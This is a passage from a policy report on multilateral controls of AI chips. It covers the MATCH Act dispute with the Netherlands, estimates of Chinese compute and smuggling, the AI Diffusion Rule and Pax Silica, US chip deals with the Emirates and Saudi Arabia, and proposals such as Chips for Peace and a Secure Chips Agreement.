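Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. The bill would give allies 150 days to align their equipment controls with American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule. According to the bill's Senate sponsor (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026), it would ban the sale and servicing of "chokepoint" equipment, including immersion DUV machines, anywhere in a country of concern. It would also cut off all facilities of five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, from foreign equipment and technical support.

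The effect of a servicing ban is uncertain. Some experts told ChinaTalk that chipmaking machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers who maintain them are Chinese and could go to work for the factories directly. Replacement parts would be harder to find, although unauthorised suppliers already sell some. Lithography would suffer most, because China has no replacement for an ASML machine that breaks down permanently.

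The MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of the Dutch company ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and that share is expected to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to the questions in the Dutch parliament. Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, also objects that the bill goes too far because it covers technology that cannot make AI chips. The same objection would apply to MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts ordinary chips.

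The MATCH Act had not become law by early December 2026, but its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, with a final vote due before the end-of-year recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it" (Xinhua, 2026, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*). If the act passes, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, citing Reuters). In June, while lobbying against the act, the same government joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

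In late 2026 the main equipment-making states agree that China should not have the most advanced chipmaking machines, but they disagree about older machines, servicing and who decides. The Dutch government says it shares its partners' general concern about uncontrolled exports, which suggests that much of the dispute is about sovereignty and lost sales. A treaty could help with sovereignty by giving the Netherlands a vote, but it would not help with lost sales unless the parties also shared the losses.

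### How much compute China has anyway

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider: Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives 4% for 2026, on assumptions it describes as generous to Huawei. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1–2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States.

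Memory limits Huawei's chip output. In Epoch AI's model, half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower type of memory that is easier to get, and about a third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. With only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This is good evidence that denial works when a coalition controls a scarce input. Acting late makes denial less effective, because Huawei had already built up a large stockpile of Samsung's memory when the American memory controls took effect at the end of 2024.

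Smuggling has offset part of the ban. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. The range is wide because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites more recent evidence from customs records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

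Estimates of China's total compute depend on whether they count smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14% of the some 20 million worldwide. Remote access, which the chip controls did not block, is one of the two largest parts of that total.

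### Do chips still limit what a developer can do?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, argues that the controls rest on an outdated idea, mainly because raw computing power matters less than it did. Developers now get much of their progress from more efficient algorithms, better model designs and cheaper ways of running finished models. Despite the controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. The article adds that smuggling is widespread and that economic gains depend increasingly on how quickly a country puts AI to use, which often takes only small models. It accepts that the controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies.

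Others have defended the opposite view, though not in direct reply. Feith argues that scale matters more and more for the most advanced AI, because a developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that equipment controls have kept SMIC at 7 nanometres, and that China's own demand for compute is growing quickly. DeepSeek is also a weaker example than it looks, because it trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until BIS closed the gap in 2023.

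Better algorithms help developers with many chips as well as those with few. A method that halves the compute a model needs also lets a developer with ten times as many chips train a model twice as large. Chatham House's argument is therefore only a limited objection to controls meant to keep a lead over China, which is Washington's aim. It is a more serious objection to a treaty that tries to keep every outsider below a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms would eventually let an outsider with 5% of the world's compute reach that level.

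Deterrence requires only that outsiders want the chips badly enough to accept conditions. They evidently do, since Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chatham House would keep export controls and add limits on training and on access to models and cloud compute. Allies would coordinate all of these measures to prevent gaps between countries.

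### Which states each kind of ban needs

A ban on supplying AI chips to states outside an agreement needs the cooperation of the main countries in the chip supply chain, which are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. The American experience suggests that one of these countries can compel the others only to a limited extent. Transit countries such as Malaysia also matter for enforcement.

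An import ban meant to hurt a chip maker outside the agreement, such as Huawei, would need the cooperation of the large countries that might otherwise buy its chips. The United States would matter most, since any one of its largest cloud companies owns more AI compute than all Chinese companies combined. But Huawei sells mainly in China, where customers want more chips than it can make, so an import ban would have little effect on its revenue at present.

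Restricting cloud compute requires cooperation from the states that host data centres, and any state with enough electricity and permission to buy chips can become a host. This coalition would have to be the broadest of the three and keep growing as data centres spread. Producers have some influence over hosts too, because they can make cooperation a condition of selling them chips.

### An illustration with a rising share of supply

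The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the world produces 100 units of AI compute a year, and the states outside an agreement together want 20 of them. Getting all the chips it wants is worth $10 billion a year to one of these states, and joining the agreement would cost it $6 billion a year in inspections and abandoned projects. Assume also that chip makers outside the agreement sell to outside states first, and that each of these states gets the same fraction of what it wants.

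| Coalition's share of supply | Units left for outsiders, who want 20 | Outsider's yearly loss from staying out | Yearly cost of joining | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 | $0 | $6bn | Stay out |
| 80% | 20 | $0 | $6bn | Stay out |
| 90% | 10 | $5bn | $6bn | Stay out |
| 95% | 5 | $7.5bn | $6bn | Join |

Until the coalition controls 80% of chip supply, threatening to cut off outsiders has no effect, because the remaining chip makers can serve all of them. Above 80%, each extra percentage point costs an outsider $0.5 billion a year, and joining becomes the better choice only at 92%.

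Smuggling can reverse the result. If the coalition's share is 95% and smugglers bring in 4 units, the outsiders have 9 of the 20 units they want. The outsider's loss falls to $5.5 billion, and it stays out. A leak of this size is realistic, since Epoch AI's middle estimate of the compute smuggled into China alone was 3% of the world's total.

New members do not always add to the pressure on outsiders to join. Suppose states that want 10 of the 20 units join at the 95% stage but make no chips. The remaining outsiders then want 10 units and have 5 to share, so each loses only $5 billion by staying out. In Barrett's coordination game, every new member makes staying out less attractive. With chips, that holds only for members that bring production into the coalition, because a member that brings only demand leaves more chips for each remaining outsider.

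The five producing states would start from a strong position. Huawei has more than half of the Chinese market by DIGITIMES's estimate, so all Chinese chip makers together probably produce less than the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s in 2026. That is about 7% of the combined output of Nvidia and the Chinese makers, and a smaller share once other American chips are counted. Chinese demand would exceed this supply, so a third country that hoped to stay outside an agreement and buy Chinese chips would be competing with Chinese buyers. Huawei is exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but it will probably have few chips to spare for the next few years.

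## The AI Diffusion Rule and Pax Silica: can US controls become treaty measures?

An AI agreement could borrow much of its trade clause from American law. The United States already has a list of controlled chips, a unit for measuring them and a rule that applies to foreign factories, and other governments could in principle adopt all three. Two American initiatives also tried to organise the chip trade across many countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how many AI chips most of the world could buy. Pax Silica, which began in December 2025, is a group of governments that want to secure AI supply chains.

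### Three groups of countries

The Biden administration announced the Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). It relaxed that requirement for some buyers, depending mainly on where they were.

| Buyer's location | Chips allowed | How to get more |
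| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 allies and partners | No limit | Not needed |
| Most other countries | 790 million TPP per country | An agreement between governments, or approved status for a company |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Licences refused by default | No route |

The White House chose the 18 for their strong protection of technology and their alignment with American security and foreign policy interests, according to its *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The group included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not Israel, Singapore, India or most members of the European Union. The refusals in the bottom row also applied to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever those companies operated, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

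An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap for a country in the middle group comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Fifty thousand chips is about 0.25% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk has since estimated for the whole world. Still, by the formula in MIRI's draft treaty, a developer with all 50,000 in one cluster would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days, and the draft would ban a run even a hundredth of that size. The caps would have kept most countries from building the very largest clusters, but not from training large models.

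Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A government could double the cap to 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with those of the United States. A company could also apply for approved status if it met American standards for cybersecurity, personnel and supply chains. With that status, a company from the middle group could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times its country's basic cap. These chips would not count towards the cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

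The rule also had several licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without a licence if the sale met certain conditions. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the exception for the 18 allies required the buyer to be both located and headquartered in one of those states. The buyer also had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without permission from BIS. It also had to promise not to rent them to outsiders for training the largest closed models, whose weights the rule also controlled. An AI agreement would need something similar to stop its members from supplying non-parties. A second exception let private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive controlled chips in order to develop, make or store them.

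The AI Diffusion Rule did not count small orders towards its national caps. A single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under this exception. Thirty unrelated buyers could therefore have imported as many chips in one year as their country's entire cap allowed. The White House reasonably wanted to spare universities and hospitals the paperwork, but a treaty with national caps would have to count such orders or accept that countries could exceed their caps.

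### How the rule ended

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Partners had reason to object, since a friendly government outside the top group faced the same basic cap as one with no particular ties to Washington and had no published test it could pass to move up.

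BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS removed most of it in November 2026, in the same regulation that extended chip controls to remote access. BIS kept the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The United States gave up the caps but still claims authority over many foreign-made AI chips, whatever their destination.

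This history would worry a government considering changing its laws in return for American chips. If it had rewritten its export controls in early 2025 to earn the doubled cap, it would have lost that reward in May through no fault of its own. The loss would have mattered little, because the caps ended too. But a later administration could just as easily have kept the caps and cancelled the reward, and the government would have had nobody to appeal to.

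### Who belongs to Pax Silica and what they promise

*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed. The EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026, as Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports, and by August there were 25 signatories.

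China is not a member of Pax Silica. Of the five states that would need to cooperate in a ban on chip supplies, at least four have signed. The fifth, Taiwan, started as a guest participant, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a research institute in Washington. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some commentators have called the group a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Judging by membership alone, that is plausible.

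The members have promised little, though. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they say they "intend" to strengthen economic and security cooperation and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. They recognise the importance of working together to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government to set its own. The text has no binding duties, no test for admission and no body to check compliance.

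Ten of the members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. It proposes five working groups, including one on technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that the signatories now treat the security of these technologies as a shared responsibility. But they have not agreed on a common list of controlled items or binding limits on exports to China, as 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out. According to the same report, some EU members worry that Washington's rules are too broad and could limit their freedom to make their own technology policy.

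Some of the practical work could help enforce a future ban. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids to build a cargo verification system, which would start in Panama and cost up to $50 million. The system would compare shipping records with customs declarations and direct inspectors to suspicious loads, which is roughly what officials need to catch smuggled chips. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

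At the launch, Jacob Helberg said that Pax Silica was meant to strengthen supply chains among its members, not to penalise non-members such as China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. If so, it lacks the central feature of the ozone treaty's trade clauses, because it does not require members to stop selling anything to states that stay out, although those states lose some investment and goodwill.

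Critics also accuse the United States of asking its partners to coordinate export controls while exempting itself, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee. CEPA quotes Pablo Chavez, of the Center for a New American Security, describing this as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Helberg responds that winning the AI race takes both the best innovation and the widest spread of American technology, and that the State Department takes part in reviewing every licence for advanced chips. That may be sensible policy for the United States, but it does not answer the complaint, because a Dutch or Japanese company that turns down Chinese orders loses the revenue, while the American government collects a fee on the orders it allows.

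Membership does not protect a country from American controls either. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, BIS filed a rule that required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, because it feared that buyers there would divert them. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule excludes qualifying buyers with American headquarters. BIS may well be right about the diversion, but a treaty would normally give a party some way to contest such a finding.

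### What a relabelled control would lack

If governments signed an AI agreement and declared existing US controls to be its trade clause, four questions would help to show whether the controls had become a treaty measure or were still American policy under a new name.

| Question | Montreal Protocol | AI Diffusion Rule | Pax Silica |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did all the parties agree the rules? | Yes | No, BIS wrote them | Yes, but there are hardly any |
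| Do the rules bind the strongest party? | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Can any state qualify? | Yes | No, though many companies could | No, Washington weighs each candidate's alignment |
| Does someone other than Washington judge compliance? | Yes, the parties together | No | Nobody judges it |

Who agreed on the rules matters because other governments have to enforce them, and the Dutch government already objects to rules made in Washington.

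If the strongest party is free to sell, outsiders get the chips anyway and its partners give up business for nothing. The Diffusion Rule did impose costs on American companies by limiting what Nvidia could export and where cloud companies could build. Even a company with the broadest approved status could place at most 7% of its worldwide AI compute in any one country outside the top group. But the rule put no limit on chips or training inside the United States, and the White House listed "keeping frontier training at home" among its benefits. An AI agreement would presumably have to limit the country where most frontier training happens.

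Open criteria matter most for deterrence, because a restriction can persuade a state to accept an agreement only if joining would end the restriction. The Diffusion Rule came closest to an open test with its approved status for companies, which depended on security standards that a company in Brazil or Poland could meet. Chinese companies could not apply, however good their security. Helberg has said that officials assess candidates for Pax Silica on their alignment with American geopolitical priorities and on what they can contribute to the supply chain. A poor country could fail both tests even if it posed no danger to anyone.

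An independent judge matters because a state that has met the criteria needs to know that it will keep its access. Treaties do not always provide this assurance either. Under MIRI's draft, an American or Chinese veto could cut off a smaller party that had followed every rule.

A control that fails all four tests can still be legal. Jaffe (2026) concludes in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* that the security exception is a powerful way around trade law's main duties, but calls the legality of American chip controls on China "a surprisingly close call".

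Relabelling American controls as treaty measures is also difficult because they have a different purpose. The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites a 2018 law under which national security requires the United States to maintain its technological leadership. BIS would therefore have considered the Diffusion Rule a failure if every state had qualified for unlimited chips, whereas a treaty's trade clause succeeds completely when every state has joined and there is nobody left to restrict.

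The administrative parts would be easier to reuse. BIS had a public tally of each country's purchases, measured in total processing performance (TPP), as well as certificates for buyers and security standards for data centres. Parties could hand the tally to a joint secretariat, apply the same standards to data centres in the United States, and give the higher allowance to any government that accepted the agreement's limits. The result would be close to a treaty measure, but only because the United States would have given up control of it.

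### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives the best answer so far to why Washington would turn its controls into treaty measures. Cullen O'Keefe, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, named the proposal after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. He proposes a club of countries that would regulate their own most advanced AI developers to a common safety standard and share the benefits of AI, especially with countries that would otherwise get little. Members would also work together to keep non-members from acquiring high-risk models, partly through export controls on chips and large amounts of cloud compute.

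The commitments are meant to support one another. Shared benefits compensate a state for the cost of regulating its companies, and export controls prevent outsiders from undercutting the states that regulate. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced chips and software.

O'Keefe expects the club to grow out of export controls because the United States cannot run those controls alone. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and the more Washington relies on the others, the more they can ask for in return. O'Keefe thinks they may want formal procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". On this view, the United States would accept limits on its own freedom because it needed its partners. Once the club had common rules, it could add safety standards and admit most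 states willing to follow them.

The early club might look like COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls during the Cold War. COCOM targeted particular states, and its members could veto one another's exports. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has neither feature (Carnegie Endowment 2015). The veto makes COCOM a useful model because it gave smaller members a say over larger members' sales. A modern version could have let the Netherlands block Nvidia's sales to China. But the states COCOM targeted could not have the restrictions lifted by joining, so O'Keefe's open membership would be a large change.

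O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international regulator supervise their AI companies directly. Instead, a central organisation would publish standards and each state would write them into its own law. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works this way. The organisation's experts would inspect members, members would assess each other, and powerful states would keep using their own intelligence services and diplomacy to find and correct failures. The United States would therefore still judge other states' compliance, but together with the organisation's experts and other members rather than alone.

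### Objections to the club

Events since 2024 have mostly gone against O'Keefe's prediction. The dispute over the MATCH Act shows that the partners have bargaining power, but the Dutch government has used it to resist American demands and has not obtained a vote on American decisions. Pax Silica doesn't give its members such a vote either. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a Pax Silica declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That is close to the opposite of O'Keefe's first commitment. The new working groups could still produce common rules, and the complaints from EU members are the kind of pressure O'Keefe had in mind. A shared control list that also restricted American sales would be good evidence that the club was forming.

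It is also unclear what the United States would gain by sharing its technology. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a supportive reply from a student at Harvard Law School, warns that poorer countries might take the technology without contributing anything, or use it against the United States. But it argues that if Washington does not make the first offer, China may make a similar one and build its own group. O'Keefe shares MIRI's worry that a state could join, collect what members receive and then leave with it.

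Members could reduce that risk by sharing things that the supplier can switch off, such as subsidised access to hosted models or capacity in a data centre abroad. O'Keefe suggests both, along with cash and support for local expertise. But a country that receives only help of this kind remains dependent on its suppliers, and it may prefer a Chinese offer with fewer conditions. O'Keefe would let recipients take the lead in saying what would attract them, which seems wise, though they might ask for the chips themselves.

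The plan works best if private companies develop most advanced AI and governments regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe concedes that both conditions may fail. A government that sees AI as vital to its security may regulate its leading companies leniently or build its own systems, and it will find regulating itself harder than regulating a company. This problem would be most serious in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. If Washington exempted military projects, for example, other members would have little reason to restrain theirs.

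The comparison with nuclear material has limits too. O'Keefe compares chips to highly enriched uranium because both are scarce inputs that suppliers can withhold, but acknowledges that chips have far more harmless uses. Denying chips to a state outside the agreement would therefore hurt its civilian economy, which makes the threat stronger but harder to justify. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and nobody yet knows whether inspectors can verify, at a cost governments will accept, how a country uses its chips.

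China is the hardest case for a club built on American controls. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, but writes that if China builds an independent chip industry, the club would be seriously weakened unless it admitted China. JOLT Digest likewise recommends admitting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not like-minded. Pax Silica selects its members in nearly the opposite way, and *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, already calls the coalition an "exclusive small circle". To admit China on equal terms, the United States would have to lift the restrictions that the coalition was built around and find some way to verify the promises China made in return.

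## Chips for the Gulf states: access in exchange for security terms

Parties to an AI agreement could also sell chips to a non-party that follows some of their rules. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, for example, lets parties trade in controlled chemicals with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that that state fully complies with the treaty's limits and trade bans. The non-party must first submit data to show this, as parties do.

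The exemption concedes very little, because a state qualifies only if it cuts its production and consumption on the treaty's schedule and stops trading with other outsiders. That is most of what membership would require, so the state can't free-ride and a CFC maker gains nothing by moving there. The parties also decide together which states qualify, so a country with chemicals to sell can't declare a good customer compliant on its own.

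The United States sells AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on conditions it sets itself. The published conditions are mostly meant to keep the chips away from China, and American officials alone decide which buyers meet them. Neither Gulf state has publicly agreed to limit the AI models it trains.

### Chips announced, licensed and running

*Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how the deals grew. When President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 is working with Nvidia and other American companies to build Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster at the centre of the campus. In November 2025, the Saudi state-backed company Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Later the same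 day, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, so Humain's licence covered less than 6% of the number it planned to buy.

| Stage | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced in 2025 | A 5-gigawatt campus | 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain |
| Licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
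| Added in 2026 | Purchases without a licence for approved buyers | About 27,000 Nvidia chips, starting in late 2026 |
| Running | First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE expected during 2026 | Some AMD systems, by the end of August 2026 |

Humain's latest plan with Nvidia covers about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or roughly 320 chips per megawatt. At that rough ratio, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 64,000 chips. The whole campus would hold about 1.6 million, around 45 times as many as G42's 2025 licence allowed.

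Deliveries have been slow. The November 2025 licences for G42 and Humain came six months after the Abu Dhabi announcement. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts as expected to operate that year. The war with Iran was an obvious reason for further delay, though Nvidia insisted that its plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Saudi Arabia has at least some working hardware, since Humain was serving customers from AMD's MI355X chips by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The number of chips installed in either country is uncertain because companies announce purchases much more readily than deliveries.

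American companies will use many of these chips. Humain's plan allots 50 of its 84 megawatts to an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Counting chips by country therefore overstates how much computing power the Gulf governments control.

### The terms for the Emirates

In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for selected buyers in the Emirates (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The exempt buyers are Emirati government agencies (including the armed forces), G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, and the rule did not change the requirements for Saudi Arabia.

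Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The decision depends on American national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of compliance. There is no international body like the Montreal Protocol's meeting of the parties for outside states or companies to apply to.

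The main published condition on G42 is that it and Core42 become American companies by 6 April 2027. Their approvals expire on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and they must apply again if they have not met the condition. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) describes this as unlimited purchases in return for becoming American within nine months. The rule does not define what becoming American involves. Presumably the aim is to put G42 more firmly under US law, which would make later penalties easier to enforce.

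The rule sets no security standard for G42's data centres and no limit on how many chips it may buy. The two governments' cooperation framework of May 2025 may contain such terms, but other countries could not rely on terms they had not seen. BIS keeps export control staff in the Emirates and works with local authorities to stop diversion. BIS's general bans on sales to blacklisted buyers and for military uses in China still apply.

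No breach by G42 or Humain seems to have been publicly confirmed, but this is only weak evidence of compliance because little about the inspections is public. Mattone reports that critics fear G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing, which would not require moving any chips. Since November 2026, a separate US rule has required licences for chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies.

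The reasons BIS gave for the July rule have little to do with AI safety. They include the Emirates' help in the American campaign against Iran and Emirati investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the chips as a reward for the help against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also points to the revenue for American technology companies.

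There is no sign that either government proposed safety terms, so nothing shows that these aims pushed any out. But the aims would make existing terms harder to enforce. If inspectors caught G42 serving a barred customer, American officials would have to weigh the breach against a wartime ally, a large investor and the American companies with servers in Abu Dhabi.

### Approving data centres in advance

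The United States sets much more detailed conditions through a programme that began in October 2024. An operator applies once for a particular data centre, and if it is approved, American sellers can ship to it without a licence for each order. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review the application, and BIS publishes the names and locations of approved sites. The operator must meet security standards and report regularly, and may have to allow inspections. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host government would also have to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure".

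The AI Diffusion Rule added longer conditions in January 2025, and they were still in US regulations in August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* cover most of what a treaty's inspectors would want to know about a site:

- **Physical security.** Server rooms may have no windows. The site needs guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and equipment that detects tampering.
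- **Cybersecurity.** An accredited outside assessor must certify every year that the site meets the standard for sensitive US government data.
- **Customers and suppliers.** The operator may not transfer chips to companies based in arms-embargoed countries. It must have no ties to certain foreign militaries and intelligence services, and must stop depending on Chinese AI chips.
- **Reporting.** Every February and August the operator must account for its chips site by site, including any that it lost, moved or resold. It must keep records for five years and let BIS audit them.

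An operator from a country outside the group of close allies also needs its government to have an arrangement with the United States. If either government cancels it, the operator can lose its approval despite following every rule. A treaty would probably need to protect operators better, or few would spend money on meeting the standards.

Parties to an AI agreement could reuse most of this list, but it would not be enough, because an operator could satisfy nearly all of it while training an extremely dangerous model in a secure building for a non-Chinese customer. The one important exception was a ban on training the largest closed models outside allied countries without permission. That ban no longer applies to anything, because BIS abolished the legal category of controlled model weights when it removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

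### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes conditions that do concern AI training. He would create an International AI Agency to set safeguards and check whether states follow them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, parties would restrict exports of large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that failed could fix the problems and ask for a new assessment.

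The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Its Article III restricts parties' exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not apply safeguards. The agency's inspectors check that nobody has diverted the material to weapons. Belfield would divide the work in the same way, so that the states selling the chips would not also judge their customers. This would be a large improvement on the arrangement with the Emirates, where the seller's government does both.

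Belfield sets out four stages:

1. Governments give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Sellers and buyers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip disappears. Inspectors audit a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build security features into new chips, such as location checks and remote switches.
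4. Parties withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The plan would affect far fewer goods than MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts ordinary phone processors. Belfield and co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips. Many steps in making AI chips also have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control.

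Chips are harder to inspect than uranium in one respect, because a complete count of them does not reveal what their owner is computing, whereas nuclear inspectors can learn a great deal by measuring the amount of material. Belfield suggests sending coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that is too busy to answer in time may be working on an undeclared training run. The inspector learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the customer's data. Even so, the agency might take a long time to build. The IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

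Belfield considers the objections that restrictions encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, divide the world into states that are allowed a technology and states that are not, and could antagonise China. Belfield replies that most assessments found smuggling fairly small, which now looks too optimistic given Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling into China. The reply about China is stronger. Belfield's agreement would let China regain access by accepting safeguards, which existing controls did not, although the agency would probably include only American allies at first.

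On the second objection, Belfield names the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent new limits. The July 2026 rule has probably made this problem worse in the Emirates, because G42 and the government can now buy chips without a licence. They would therefore see the agency's safeguards as a new burden rather than a condition of access.

### What a supplier can do after a breach

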